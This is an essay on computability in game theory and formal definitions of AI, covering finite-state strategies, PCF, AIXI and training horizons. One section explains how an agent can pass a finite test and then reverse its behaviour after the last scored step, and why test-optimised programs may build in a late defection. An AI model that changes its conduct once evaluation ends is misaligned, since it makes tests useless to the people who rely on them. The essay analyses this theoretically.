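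Many computable strategies are not finite-state. One example is to cooperate only in prime-numbered rounds. Suppose a machine with k states could play this strategy, and let its opponent always cooperate. The machine's next state then depends only on its current one. Some state must occur twice within the first k + 1 rounds, and from then on the machine repeats a cycle of some length r. Let q be a prime larger than the round in which the cycle begins. The machine cooperates in round q, so it must also cooperate in round q + r·q, which is a whole number of cycles later. But q + r·q = q(1 + r), which is not prime. So no finite-state machine can play this strategy.

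The memory this strategy needs grows slowly. A program must count the rounds, which takes 20 bits at round one million and 30 bits at round one billion, and it needs some working space for the divisions. As Dobrev notes, real computers are finite-state machines, so every real computer would eventually fail at this strategy. With just a 100-bit counter, the failure would come too late for anyone to observe.

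Finite memory also makes it possible to decide whether two agents implement the same strategy, which no algorithm can do for programs in general. For two finite-state machines, an algorithm can explore every combination of states they reach when given the same observations, and check whether their actions always agree. If the machines have j and k states, there are at most j·k combinations to check. For tit for tat and GRIM, the algorithm finds a disagreement in the third round if the other player defects in the first and cooperates in the second. Game theorists including Ariel Rubinstein and Itzhak Gilboa have studied repeated games in which the players are restricted to finite-state machines.

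### Finite strategies and programs in PCF

In the 1990s, computer scientists proved an exact correspondence between certain finite strategies and the programs of a small language called PCF. Dana Scott designed PCF to study what programs mean. It has numbers, truth values, conditionals and recursion, and its functions can take other functions as arguments. Programs and their parts are called *terms*. *Game semantics* represents each term as a strategy in a dialogue between Player, which stands for the term, and Opponent, which stands for the rest of the computation.

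For a term that adds two numbers, Opponent begins by asking for the result. Player asks for the first number, and Opponent answers 3. Player asks for the second, Opponent answers 4, and Player answers 7. A player may ask a question only if the dialogue so far justifies it, and the players must answer the most recent unanswered question first.

Hyland and Ong (2000), in *On Full Abstraction for PCF*, require Player's strategy to be *innocent*, meaning that Player's move depends only on its *view*, the part of the history that matters at that point. An innocent strategy is *compact* if its rule consists of finitely many pairs of a view and a move. For example, a strategy that adds two numbers from 0 to 9, and doesn't respond to larger ones, needs 111 pairs: one for the opening question, ten for the possible first numbers, and a hundred for the possible combinations of the two numbers. Addition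 of all whole numbers is not compact, since it would need infinitely many pairs.

Their theorem is that the compact innocent strategies of each PCF type correspond one to one with the *finite canonical forms* of that type. These are terms in a standard shape, written in PCF with an added construct for definition by cases. The proof recovers the term from the strategy, beginning with Player's response to the opening question:

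- If Player does not respond, the term is the undefined term.
- If Player answers with a number, the term is that number.
- If Player asks about one of its arguments, the term is a list of cases, one for each answer that Player can deal with. How Player continues after each answer is a smaller strategy, and so is how it supplies any information that the argument requests. The same procedure turns these smaller strategies into terms.

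Because the strategy has a finite rule, the procedure ends. The result resembles the lookup table, with one table nested inside another.

PCF does not have the added construct, but a chain of conditionals can replace it: if the value is 0 do this, if it is 1 do that, and so on. The chain may repeat the question for the same value, so its dialogue differs from that of the original strategy. Swapping one term for the other never changes a program's result, so the two terms are *observationally equivalent*. *A Concrete Representation of Observational Equivalence for PCF* (2010) gives the example of adding two numbers from left to right or from right to left. The order of questions differs between the two strategies, but no innocent strategy can distinguish them.

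Abramsky, Jagadeesan and Malacaria proved a similar theorem in 1993, at about the same time as Hyland and Ong, and describe it in *Full Abstraction for PCF* (2013). Their strategies are *history-free*, meaning that Player's move depends only on Opponent's last move. Like Hyland and Ong, they need a simple extension of PCF to define every compact strategy. Both groups also show that, up to observational equivalence, PCF defines every strategy with a computable rule, including addition of all whole numbers. *Intensionality, Definability and Computation* (2017) summarises these results by stating that every compact, and even every recursive, strategy is definable by a PCF term, which is correct allowing for the extension and observational equivalence.

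An innocent strategy with an infinite, uncomputable rule corresponds to an infinitely long canonical form, which is not a program. Hyland and Ong show that a PCF term can still define the strategy, up to observational equivalence, if the term may call one extra function from numbers to numbers. That function can encode everything uncomputable about the strategy.

"Compact" differs from Dobrev's sense of "finite" because it doesn't limit the length of play. Opponent may ask for the same information repeatedly, and each time Player's view returns to what it was before, so the same few pairs cover dialogues of any length.

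Innocence is also essential, as one of Hyland and Ong's counterexamples shows. There are two ways to compute "x or y" for truth values, by evaluating x first or y first. Consider a strategy that receives one of these functions and determines which it is. It observes which argument the function requests first, supplies "true", and receives the answer "true" in either case. It then answers "true" if the function requested x first and "false" if it requested y. This takes only a few moves, so the strategy has a finite table and a Turing machine can play it. No PCF term can define it, because after the function has answered, Player's view no longer includes how the function reached its answer. A language with variables that a program can overwrite can define it. So every finite strategy has a program in the general sense, but whether a given language contains one depends on how the language lets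 its programs interact. A version of PCF in which computations can run in parallel needed its own proof of finite definability, which *Disentangling Parallelism and Interference in Game Semantics* (2021) gives.

PCF also provides a natural example of finite objects that no single algorithm can produce. If we restrict the language to truth values, each type has only finitely many observationally distinct terms, so a finite table of them exists. But Abramsky and colleagues report that Ralph Loader proved observational equivalence undecidable even for this restricted language, so no algorithm can take any type and produce its table.

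### Hibbard's case for finite sets

Hibbard argues that definitions of AI should use only finite sets. Universal AI like Hutter's is uncomputable because the halting problem is undecidable, and the halting problem is undecidable only because Turing machines have unlimited tape. Hibbard considers these difficulties unnecessary if the universe can hold only finitely many bits. Lloyd's limit on that number grows with the square of the universe's age, so Hibbard allows 10^124 bits, enough for another trillion years. He says a much larger limit would work equally well, as long as it is finite.

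On these assumptions, the universe has at most 2^(10^124) states, so there are only finitely many possible actions, observations, histories and policies. Anything in the universe can represent only numbers from a finite set, which rules out uncomputable probabilities, so every policy in this framework is a finite table.

Hibbard also replaces the Turing machines that AIXI uses as models of its environment. His models are programs in the restricted language described above, with a source of random numbers added. The agent looks for the program q that best explains its history h, which is the one with the highest value of

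P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|)

where P(h | q) is the probability that q produces the observations in h, given the agent's actions, and |q| is the length of q in bits. There are infinitely many programs to consider, but a lookup table makes the search finite. One program simply lists the observations in h and prints them in order. If this program is n bits long, its value is 2^(−n), because it produces the observations with certainty. Any program longer than n bits has a lower value, so the agent only has to compare programs of up to n bits. Each of them halts, so the comparison ends. The search takes exponentially long in the length of the history, and Hibbard presents it as a theoretical framework and not as a practical method.

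Hibbard's other reason concerns agents that act only on what they can prove. An agent that builds a successor may want to prove that the successor's logic is consistent. For logics strong enough to describe ordinary arithmetic, Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem imply that the agent can prove this only if the successor's logic is weaker than its own. With a finite domain, an algorithm can decide every statement by checking cases. For example, in arithmetic with only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, where 1 + 2 = 0, it can check whether every number has a partner that adds to it to make 0 by doing nine additions. Hibbard concludes that an agent reasoning about a finite universe can avoid Gödel's obstacle.

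He concedes that an agent inside a finite universe would lack the resources to evaluate his formulas, and might be unable to find a proof or run the decision procedure. This weakens the argument considerably. Restricting it to finite sets turns uncomputable problems into computable ones that nobody can solve, which does not obviously help an agent with limited resources.

Hibbard's counts also raise a problem for the claim that every finite strategy is computable. He limits the number of programs to the number of states of the universe, because a program has to be stored somewhere. But he puts the number of policies at the number of states raised to the power of the number of histories, which is vastly larger. So almost none of these policies can have a program that fits in the universe. The rest count as computable only if we allow programs too large to exist, which is the kind of idealisation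 Hibbard wanted to avoid.

In his 2025 article, Dobrev takes the opposite view of infinity. He accepts that real computers are finite but finds the theory simpler if a computer has unlimited memory and an AI has an unlimited lifespan. This seems the better choice for asking what is computable, since the answer is trivial if everything is finite. Neither idealisation is enough for asking what a machine could do unless time and memory are also limited.

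### Whether Dobrev's argument works

Dobrev's 2018 argument is valid for the strategies he had in mind, which are deterministic, use strings of fixed length as actions and observations, and last for at most 1,000 games of limited length. Each one therefore has a program, namely its lookup table. In principle, an exhaustive search like the one he described in 2005 would either find a strategy that scores above 0.7 or show that there is none, because the test worlds never compute for more than 1,000 steps per move.

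But the argument shows very little about AI, because it applies to every other strategy with the same horizon and alphabets. The halting-based strategy is also computable if it stops after a million steps. A designer needs a program short enough to store and fast enough to use, and a finite horizon doesn't guarantee either.

The argument also fails without a finite horizon, which Dobrev drops in his later definition. He defines AI there as a computable policy that comes sufficiently close to the best policy, which is uncomputable.

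## Can the best strategy be computed?

Some strategies have no program, but this matters only if one of them does better than every program. This happens in some games, even when the opponent follows a short and fairly fast program.

### A game of three moves

In 1957, Michael Rabin described a game in which one player can always win but no program can always win for that player. Suppes (1958) explains the idea in a short review. Both players know a computable function g from whole numbers to whole numbers. Player I names a number i, Player II hears it and names a number j, and Player I then names a number k. Player I wins if g(k) = i + j, and otherwise Player II wins. A referee can determine the winner by computing g(k) and comparing it with i + j.

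Let G be the set of all values that g takes. Player II wins by choosing j so that i + j is outside G, because then no k satisfies g(k) = i + j. If infinitely many numbers are outside G, such a j exists for every i, so Player II has a winning strategy.

Rabin took G to be a *simple set*. This means that a program can list the members of G, and infinitely many numbers lie outside it, but no program can list infinitely many of those outside numbers. Player I has no winning strategy in this game. Suppose a program computed a winning reply f(i) for Player II for every i. Another program could then list i + f(i) for i = 0, 1, 2, …. This list would contain infinitely many different numbers, since i + f(i) is at least i, and all of them would lie outside G. This contradicts the definition of a simple set, so no program computes a winning strategy for Player II.

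Kolmogorov complexity gives an example of a simple set. Call a number compressible if some program that prints it is more than 20 bits shorter than the number written in binary. A program can list the compressible numbers by running all programs in rotation. Player I's last move k can encode a short program and a running time. Let g(k) be the compressible number that this program prints in that time, or some fixed compressible number if it prints none. Player II then has to find an incompressible number that is at least i. No program can always do this, because its output for a huge i with a short description would also have a short description, and so be compressible. Much the same argument shows that no program computes Kolmogorov complexity.

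The game lasts only three moves, but each move can be any whole number. If no move could be above a million, a finite table would cover every position.

Player II's winning strategy is limit-computable. A program can track the smallest j for which i + j has not yet turned out to be in G. This candidate changes finitely often and ends at a winning reply. But Player II has to move at some point and cannot tell whether the current candidate is final. Suppes also reports that if Player II uses the same computable strategy in repeated games, Player I can find a way to beat it after finitely many games.

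A program that tosses coins can do much better in the version with compressible numbers. Fewer than one in 500,000 numbers of any given length is compressible, so Player II will almost always win by picking a random total longer than i. This fails for other choices of G, called hypersimple sets, where no computable way of randomising guarantees Player II some fixed positive chance of winning whatever i is.

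Some games are harder still. Theorists compare them using the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which ranks imaginary machines by how powerful they are. Ordinary programs are at level 1. Programs with a halting oracle are at level 2, which is all Rabin's game needs, and they can compute exactly the limit-computable functions. These machines cannot solve their own halting problem. Adding an oracle for that problem gives level 3, and so on.

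Blass (1972), in *Complexity of Winning Strategies*, studied games in which two players take turns naming whole numbers until a program can determine who has won. Every play ends, but there may be no limit on how long it takes. One player always has a winning strategy, but Blass constructed a game whose winning strategies lie outside every level of the hierarchy. Player I names a number n, and Player II says whether n belongs to a certain set A. Player II can be sure of winning the rest of the game only if that answer was right. Any winning strategy therefore gives the right answer for every n, and A can be chosen so that it also lies outside every level.

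### A best response that no program can play

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player has only two moves, so a program can play any deterministic strategy for a fixed number of rounds. When play never ends, some computable strategies have a best response but no computable one. Vicki Knoblauch proved this in 1994 for players who care about their long-run average payoff, and John Nachbar and William Zame proved a similar result in 1996 for players who discount future payoffs. Dargaj and Simonsen later worked out which games have such strategies under long-run average payoffs.

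The proofs use two sets that no program can tell apart. Let A contain every number n for which machine n, given n as its input, halts with output 0. Let B contain every n for which it halts with some other output. If the machine never halts, n is in neither set. To tell the sets apart, a program must always halt and answer "A" for every member of A and "B" for every member of B. It may give either answer for all other numbers, so the task seems easier than the halting problem, which also requires identifying the machines that run forever.

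However, no program can do it. Suppose one did, printing 1 for "A" and 0 for "B", and let k be its own number. If it prints 0 when given k, then k is in A, so it should have printed 1. If it prints 1, then k is in B, so it should have printed 0. Two sets like these are called *recursively inseparable*.

Dargaj and Simonsen show how an opponent can use these sets to test a player. Suppose the opponent plays GRIM, which defects forever after any defection, but treats rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on as tests. In round 2^t, the player's move answers a question about t, where cooperating means "A" and defecting means "B". The opponent hasn't yet determined the right answer, so it cooperates for now. In later rounds it runs machine t for longer and longer. If the machine halts and the player's answer was wrong, the opponent defects forever.

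This opponent is a program that doesn't need much computation. By round one million it has set 19 tests and has to run only 19 machines, each for at most a million steps.

A player who cooperates in ordinary rounds and gets every test right earns a long-run average of 3 per round, because the tests become too rare to affect the average. Suppose instead that the player is a program. Since the opponent is also a program, a third program could simulate the whole match and extract the player's answers to the tests. If every answer were right, this third program would tell A and B apart, which is impossible. So any program that cooperates in all ordinary rounds must fail some test, and the opponent eventually detects the failure. From then on the program earns at most 1 per round. A program that defects in an ordinary round is punished in the same way.

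The best response therefore averages 3, while no program averages more than 1, which a program can get by always defecting. Against a player who answers correctly, the opponent also averages 3, and neither player can gain by changing strategy.

Such an exam needs a threat. A player's *minmax payoff* is what the player gets in a round if the opponent makes the most damaging move and the player makes the best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, the most damaging move is to defect, and the best reply earns 1. Since a player can otherwise earn up to 5, the opponent can threaten to lower the player's payoff by defecting.

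In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Every move can be beaten, so the minmax payoff is 1, the highest payoff in the game. If the opponent's strategy has a program, the player has a computable best response, which is to run that program before each round and play the move that beats its output.

Dargaj and Simonsen prove that, under long-run average payoffs, some computable strategy has a best response but no computable best response if and only if the player can earn strictly more than the minmax payoff in a single round. The player must also have at least two available moves. They state this requirement only for their results on equilibria, but a player with one available move cannot fail a test. Checking whether a game meets these conditions takes one pass through its payoff table.

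If both players must also be in equilibrium, the condition is slightly stronger, because some equilibrium of the repeated game must give the player more than the minmax payoff. Deadlock, a relative of the prisoner's dilemma in which both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, does not meet this condition. An opponent in Deadlock can still use a strategy to which no program is a best response, but not as part of an equilibrium.

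### Predictors and evaders

The exam defeats every program with a single opponent. Finding an opponent that defeats one particular program is even easier. If a program p always halts and predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far, we can define a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of p's prediction. For example, if p starts by predicting 0 and then predicts 1 after seeing a 1, the sequence starts 1, 0. p is wrong about every bit, even though a program can print the sequence by running p and reversing its predictions.

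Every computable sequence has a program that predicts it perfectly, namely the one that prints it. But by the same diagonal argument, no single program predicts all computable sequences, or even gets at least one bit right in each. So having a computable best response to each opponent is not enough if the player doesn't know which opponent it faces.

The program that prints the sequence needs a little more time than p does. Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* gives a theorem about the effect of extra time in a game between two programs, a predictor and an evader, that see each other's past moves. The predictor tries to match the evader's next bit, and the evader tries to make the two bits differ. Let f be any computable increasing function. A single predictor can learn to predict every evader that, from some round on, takes fewer than f(n) steps to choose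 its nth bit, meaning that it makes only finitely many mistakes against each. A single evader can also learn to evade every predictor with the same time limit.

The winning program needs a lot of computing time to do this. In round n, it runs every program of up to n bits for up to f(n) steps and bases its move on the results. By round 30, that is about two billion programs. If f can be computed using only loops whose length is fixed in advance, the winning program's running time also has a bound that can be computed this way. But the winning program can't stay well within the limit f. If it did, an evader could simulate it, do the opposite and still finish within the limit.

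Hibbard proves the same result for finite-state machines, with the number of states in place of time. His predictor simulates every evader with at most m states, discards those that don't match the moves so far, and copies the first one left on its list. For two states and a fixed starting state, there are 256 possible machines. Each wrong prediction removes at least one, so the predictor makes at most 255 mistakes. For ten states there are about 10^26 machines, and the predictor has to keep track of them all.

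### How far AIXI is from computable

Leike and Hutter prove that no program computes AIXI, whichever universal machine defines its prior. If one did, we could write an environment that runs it alongside the agent. The environment would give no reward while the agent makes the same moves as AIXI, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first makes a different move.

This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight in AIXI's prior, say 1/1,000. AIXI earns nothing in it and over time learns to expect nothing. On a scale where earning 1 at every future step is worth 1, the value AIXI expects from continuing eventually falls below 1/1,000. But the weight of the true environment has not fallen, because everything AIXI has observed matches that environment exactly. A different move would earn 1 at every future step there, so its expected value is at least 1/1,000. AIXI should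 therefore make a different move, which contradicts the assumption that it was following its own program.

The same trap works against any deterministic agent with a program. The agent gets no reward in an environment where a single different action would have been enough to get some. AIXI escapes these traps. If it kept taking the same actions as the program, its expected reward from continuing would eventually fall below its expected reward from switching, and it would switch.

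Like the halting-based strategy, AIXI has a program for each fixed lifetime of m steps, but no one program gives its moves for every m. Leike and Hutter therefore treat the lifetime as an input. They locate AIXI and some related agents at these levels of the arithmetical hierarchy:

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Level 2 | Level 1 |
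| AIXI with the lifetime as an input | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| AIXI with discounting, original definition | Level 4 | Level 3 |
| AIXI with discounting, revised definition | Level 3 | Level 2 |

These levels are upper limits. ε is any fixed positive margin, however small.

In every row, requiring only a near-optimal agent lowers the level by one, because the agent no longer has to recognize exact ties. Suppose a program estimates the values of two actions more and more precisely. If the values differ, the program eventually determines which is larger. If they are equal, it can never confirm this, because a tiny difference could still appear later. An agent that accepts a loss of ε can take the action that looks better once both estimates are accurate enough, since either action will do if the two are nearly tied. The allowed loss can even shrink towards zero over time, at any computable rate.

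The original definition is a level higher than the revised one for a different reason. Some of AIXI's candidate environments may stop producing observations, and the original definition counts only rewards in histories that go on forever. Suppose one action earns 1 and then the environment ends, while another earns 0.01 and the environment continues without further reward. Under the original definition, the agent chooses the action that earns 0.01. The revised definition counts every reward, so the agent chooses the action that earns 1. The revised total is also easier to approximate, because looking further ahead can only add to it.

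With this change, Leike and Hutter obtain a version of AIXI that is limit-computable and within ε of optimal. They consider limit computability essential because they think an ideal agent that no ordinary program could approximate would be useless for guiding practical research.

But limit-computability is less useful to an agent than to a mathematician, because an agent has to act. Suppose a machine runs the approximating program for an hour before each move and then acts on the program's latest answer. The machine is following a computable strategy, which may differ from the ideal one at any step. Because the machine's strategy is computable, there is also an environment that gives it no reward as long as it follows that strategy.

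In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter proposed a computable alternative called AIXItl. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per move. Each program must output an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. Before acting, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps the programs proved never to overestimate their reward. On each move, it runs these programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. No program within the limits that has such a proof gives a higher estimate than the one AIXItl acts on.

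AIXItl ignores good programs whose estimates it can't verify, and it is far too slow to run. It takes about 2^l · t steps per move, so for l = 100 it needs about 10^30 times as much time as the programs it chooses from. Like Hibbard's predictor, it performs well against a class of programs by using far more time than any of them.

### Players who learn about each other

Environments can contain other agents who are also looking for a best response. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in a repeated game can learn to predict each other and end up close to an equilibrium. Each starts with a prior over the others' strategies and plays a best response to it. The result requires each player's prior to give positive weight, a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do.

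It is easy to find small sets of strategies that contain a best response to any mixture of their members. In the prisoner's dilemma, one such set consists of the strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until another player defects, and then defect forever. Players who expect opponents from this set can respond optimally with a strategy from the same set. The set of all computable strategies lacks this property, because a best response to a mixture of them may not be computable. Nachbar and others proved that no set of strategies can meet several natural requirements at once.

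*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a large set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and a best response to every reasonable prior over the set itself. Its members are programs that toss coins and query a reflective oracle. A program can query whether a given machine, which may use the same oracle, will take a certain action with probability above p. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

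The random answers block the diagonal argument. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether it will take action C with probability above 1/2, then takes D if the answer is yes and C if it is no. A definite answer would always be wrong. If the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the machine takes C with probability exactly 1/2, and either answer is allowed. The oracle also handles the ties that made AIXI harder to compute. It can compare the values of two actions, and if they are equal, its answer is random, but either action is as good as the other.

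Randomness also lets the set avoid Nachbar's impossibility result. One of his requirements is, roughly, that for every randomising strategy in the set, the set also contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions the randomising strategy might well take. The set that Wyeth and colleagues construct doesn't meet this requirement.

For games whose rules the players know, they prove convergence of the kind Kalai and Lehrer described. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Players who care almost only about the next round end up choosing heads and tails about equally often.

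If the players don't know the game, a best response to the prior may not be good enough, because a player who thinks exploring is too dangerous may never learn. Wyeth and colleagues instead use *Thompson sampling*. The player picks a possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, plays the best strategy for it for a while, and then picks again. Wyeth and colleagues prove that there are limit-computable strategies of this kind for any computable game. As play continues, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to 1.

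This result is striking because the players need not know at first that they have opponents. But as with AIXI, it doesn't give a program anyone could run, because a limit-computable strategy may need unlimited time to settle on a move. All the players must also use the same reflective oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for real players. They suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

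### When a near-best program is enough

A program that comes close to the best strategy would usually be good enough for an agent. Whether such a program exists depends on how the game is scored and what the agent knows.

A near-best program can exist even when no best strategy does. Dargaj and Simonsen describe an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma who defects until the player first defects, in round t. After that, the opponent defects in rounds that are multiples of t + 1 and cooperates in the others. A player who keeps defecting after round t averages 5 − 4/(t + 1), which is 4.6 for t = 9 and 4.96 for t = 99. No strategy is best because the player can always do better by waiting longer to defect, but never defecting gives the worst result of all. Still, a simple program that first defects in round 399 comes within 0.01 of the upper limit of 5.

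In the exam, by contrast, every program falls short of the best response by at least 2 points per round. This comparison is arguably unfair to programs that learn, since a single early mistake permanently lowers their average. Lance Fortnow and Duke Whang showed in 1994 that the problem remains even when a program is compared only with strategies that make the same opening moves, which gives it a grace period of any finite length. For the prisoner's dilemma, they found a strategy that can be computed quickly, but to which no program is even eventually a near-best response, for any margin.

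Showing this takes an opponent that forgives. If the opponent punished forever after catching a program, always defecting would be the best anyone could do from then on, and a program can do that. Dargaj and Simonsen's results on equilibria use an opponent that, if it discovers a mistake in round T, defects until round T² and then cooperates again. Every program makes infinitely many mistakes, because otherwise someone could add a table of corrections to it and tell A and B apart. So the opponent catches it again and again. If this happens in round 100, the program's average is at most 1.04 by round 10,000, and later punishments bring it even closer to 1. A player who answers every test correctly from some point onwards still averages 3, however late that point is.

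Even with a fixed lifetime, near-best programs may not exist for an agent that doesn't know its environment. Leike and Hutter build a universal machine whose prior gives one environment a weight of 1/2. In this environment, the agent receives a signal that stands for a number n and then chooses between two actions. The first earns 1/2 at every later step. The second earns 1 at every later step if machine n halts, but if machine n never halts, the environment eventually ends. An agent within 1/9 of the optimum has to take the second action exactly when machine n halts, so no program can play this way for all n and all lifetimes. This universal machine is artificial, and the proof doesn't show that the same holds for more natural ones.

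The most favourable case is an agent that discounts future rewards and knows its opponent's program. Leike and Hutter show that if that program always halts, a computable strategy can come within any fixed margin of the best response. The agent looks far enough ahead that the remaining rewards hardly matter, and chooses the best plan up to that point. In the prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9, everything after the first 81 rounds is worth less than 0.01 in total. One algorithm can find such a strategy for every such opponent and every margin.

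Finding the best strategy by checking every way to play may still be too slow to be practical. There are 2^81 ways to play 81 rounds, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would take about 77 million years. A good strategy against a simple opponent such as GRIM is much easier to find, but a general method must also work against opponents that aren't simple.

Discounting also changes what counts as success in the exam. The first 81 rounds include only six tests, and a program only has to avoid mistakes that the opponent would discover within that time. The opponent will probably catch the program in a mistake eventually and then defect forever. Discounted to the first round, the loss is almost zero, but once the opponent defects, the player earns 1 per round instead of 3.

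## How an agent behaves after a fixed training horizon

Under Dobrev's 2018 definition, what an AI program does after its first 1,000 games "will remain undetermined". Any definition with a fixed horizon leaves later behavior undetermined, because many longer strategies are identical up to that horizon.

### Many ways to continue

With two actions and two observations, there are 128 strategies for three steps. To extend one to a fourth step, we choose an action for each of the eight possible sequences of three observations, so each strategy has 2^8 = 256 extensions. If the three-step strategy is tit for tat, one extension continues to play tit for tat and another does the opposite on all eight sequences. On any one sequence, 128 extensions cooperate and 128 defect. If all extensions are equally likely, knowing the first three steps does not help predict the fourth. If play never ends, each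 three-step strategy has uncountably many extensions, most of which no program can compute.

Even if an agent must be a program, its score on a finite test does not determine what it does afterward. A programmer can take a program that passes the test and add a counter that reverses the program's choices after the last scored step. The new program gets the same score as the original. A longer test would detect this reversal, but would miss one set to start after the longer test ends.

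### Whether simplicity rules out a late change

A program that changes its behaviour at step T is longer than one that doesn't, because it has to contain or compute T, which takes about K(T) bits, and it needs some bits for the instruction to change. If the instruction and T take ten bits each, Solomonoff's weighting gives the program that changes about a millionth of the weight of the program that doesn't.

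This makes a late change unlikely but doesn't rule it out, and it protects least against changes at round numbers. A typical 100-digit number takes about 332 bits to specify, but 10^100 takes far fewer, and so does 1,000. A change exactly at the end of a test of 1,000 games is therefore among those that take the fewest bits to specify.

A longer test reduces the danger. On a universal machine where no program is the beginning of another, the weights 2^(−K(T)) for all T add up to less than 1, so the total weight of changes still to come tends to zero as the test gets longer. But no program can calculate, for each j, a test length N(j) beyond which the remaining weight is below 2^(−j). If one could, the number N(j) + 1 would have a complexity above j, yet a short program could compute it from j, which is a contradiction for large j.

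A more serious problem is that a simplicity prior describes programs chosen for being short, while a test selects programs for their scores. Suppose the test is 1,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against GRIM, without discounting. Cooperating throughout earns 3,000 points, but cooperating for 999 rounds and defecting in the last earns 3,002, the highest possible score. The best program for this test must therefore contain the horizon. If both programs play another 1,000 rounds, the one that always cooperates reaches 6,000 points. The other can reach 4,002 at most, because GRIM defects forever after its opponent defects once.

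Dobrev's test gives programs a similar incentive, because his worlds keep the contents of their tapes from one game to the next. A move that wins game 1,000 but ruins every later game doesn't lower a program's score.

### Discounting and the effective horizon

The usual way to avoid a last step is to discount the reward at step t by γ^t. After n steps, a share γ^n of the total weight remains. This share falls to about 1% after 459 steps at γ = 0.99 and after 4,603 steps at γ = 0.999. The number of steps that carry nearly all the weight is called the *effective horizon*. For an effective horizon of a million steps by the same 1% standard, γ would have to be about 0.999995.

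In the 2025 journal version of his revised definition, Dobrev objects that discounting therefore only appears to take the whole of an endless life into account. He claims that for any γ and any margin, there is an opening stretch of life whose success, divided by the success of the whole life, is within that margin of 1. This fails if the first reward arrives after that stretch. But rewards after the first n steps add at most a share γ^n of the maximum total, which is enough for his point.

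An agent can thus play perfectly for 459 steps, earn nothing ever again and still come within 1% of the maximum. A strategy with exactly the highest value, however, has to be optimal after every history it can reach, since otherwise a better continuation would raise its total. A standard for near-optimal strategies can likewise require good play throughout if it applies after every history, with the weights restarted from that point, so that the effective horizon moves forward with the agent.

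Dobrev also objects to the preferences that discounting gives an agent. He calls a preference for early rewards "greed", and thinks that even an agent with γ close to 1 gives too much weight to how soon it succeeds. In his view, such an agent also postpones bad outcomes for no good reason. In a lost game of chess, it would prolong the play because a later defeat counts for less, whereas a person would often resign.

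But some greed is useful, as Dobrev learned when he and his students wrote a chess program. It looked three moves ahead and treated a win in one, two or three moves as equally good. Once it found a win, it kept postponing it, so the win stayed three moves away. Making earlier wins more valuable fixed this.

### Fixed lifespans and moving horizons

Hutter begins with a fixed lifespan of m steps, as in his one-line formula for AIXI. The agent's plans are consistent over time, because at every step it maximises the reward remaining up to the same final step m. But it looks fewer steps ahead as it approaches m, and at the last step it has no reason to explore or to avoid lasting damage.

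Hutter then lets m grow and studies the average reward per step. He calls a policy *self-optimizing* for a class of environments if its average approaches the best possible average in every one of them. He proves that if any policy is self-optimizing for a class, so is the policy that maximises expected reward under a prior giving every environment in the class positive weight. Suppose a comparison policy falls short of the best possible average by at most 0.0001 in each environment. Its shortfalls, weighted by the prior, then sum to at most 0.0001, and the sum for the policy that maximises expected reward can't be larger. In an environment with weight 1/1,000, the maximising policy therefore falls short by at most 0.1, and this limit shrinks as the comparison policy improves.

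However, the prior's best policy depends on m. The theorem compares agents built for longer and longer lifetimes, and doesn't cover how any one agent behaves after its own lifetime ends. The condition also excludes some simple classes of environments. Suppose a class contains two environments, each with two doors. In the first, the left door leads to a reward at every later step and the right door leads to no reward at all. In the second, the doors are reversed. If the agent must choose without any clue and can't go back, no policy does well in both.

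A *moving horizon* avoids the last step by having the agent always look the same number of steps ahead, but the agent's plans may then be inconsistent over time. Suppose an agent can take a prize once, and the prize is worth k/(k + 1) at step k, so it grows from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and so on. An agent with a ten-step window, including the current step, plans to take the prize at the last step in the window. The window moves forward at every step, so the agent keeps postponing and never takes the prize. An agent with a fixed lifespan of 100 steps takes it at step 100, and one that discounts future rewards by γ = 0.9 per step takes it at step 3, as planned.

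An agent that foresees its own delays can do better. We can treat the agent at each step as a separate player who knows what the later ones will do. Each player waits if a later one within its window will take the prize, and otherwise takes it at once. This leads to ten possible arrangements, one for taking the prize at each of the first ten steps, and looking ten steps ahead doesn't determine which one the agent follows.

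Discounting by γ^t doesn't cause such reversals. The relative weight of two steps depends only on the number of steps between them, so it stays the same as both come closer.

### Long-run averages

A third possibility is to score an endless life by its long-run average reward, which no finite stretch affects. A player who loses the first 10^100 games and wins all the others gets the best possible score, and a player with the reverse record gets the worst. So a finite test, however long, gives no information about the score without an assumption about how the player will continue.

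Dobrev built his revised definition on long-run averages in a 2022 preprint. He presented it as independent of the length of life and of the complexity of the world. The journal version of 2025 adds the objections to discounting, and no longer lists independence from the world's complexity as an improvement. (Both versions also claim independence from the language that describes the world.)

The observation "good" earns a reward of 1, "bad" earns −1, and all others earn 0. The *success* of a finite life is its average reward per step. The success of an endless life is the limit of that average, if the limit exists. If the average keeps moving between two values, Dobrev uses their midpoint. For example, if one good step is followed by two bad, four good, eight bad and so on, the average eventually swings between about 1/3 and −1/3, so the success is 0.

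If agents were judged by success alone, a careless agent could do as well as a careful one. In a world where every mistake can be repaired, it could blunder for a million steps and still reach the highest average. Dobrev therefore gives each life a *grade*, a list of numbers that starts with the success, followed by the reward at step 1, the reward at step 2 and so on. He compares two grades by the first place where they differ, as a dictionary orders words.

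When two lives have the same long-run success, the grade breaks the tie greedily, favoring the one with the higher reward at the first step where they differ. Suppose one life earns 1 at the first step and −1 at each of the next million, while another with the same success earns 0 at the first step and 1 at each of the next million. The first life gets the higher grade. Dobrev describes this rule as equivalent to an infinitely small discount factor, so the impatience he objected to returns whenever long-run success is tied.

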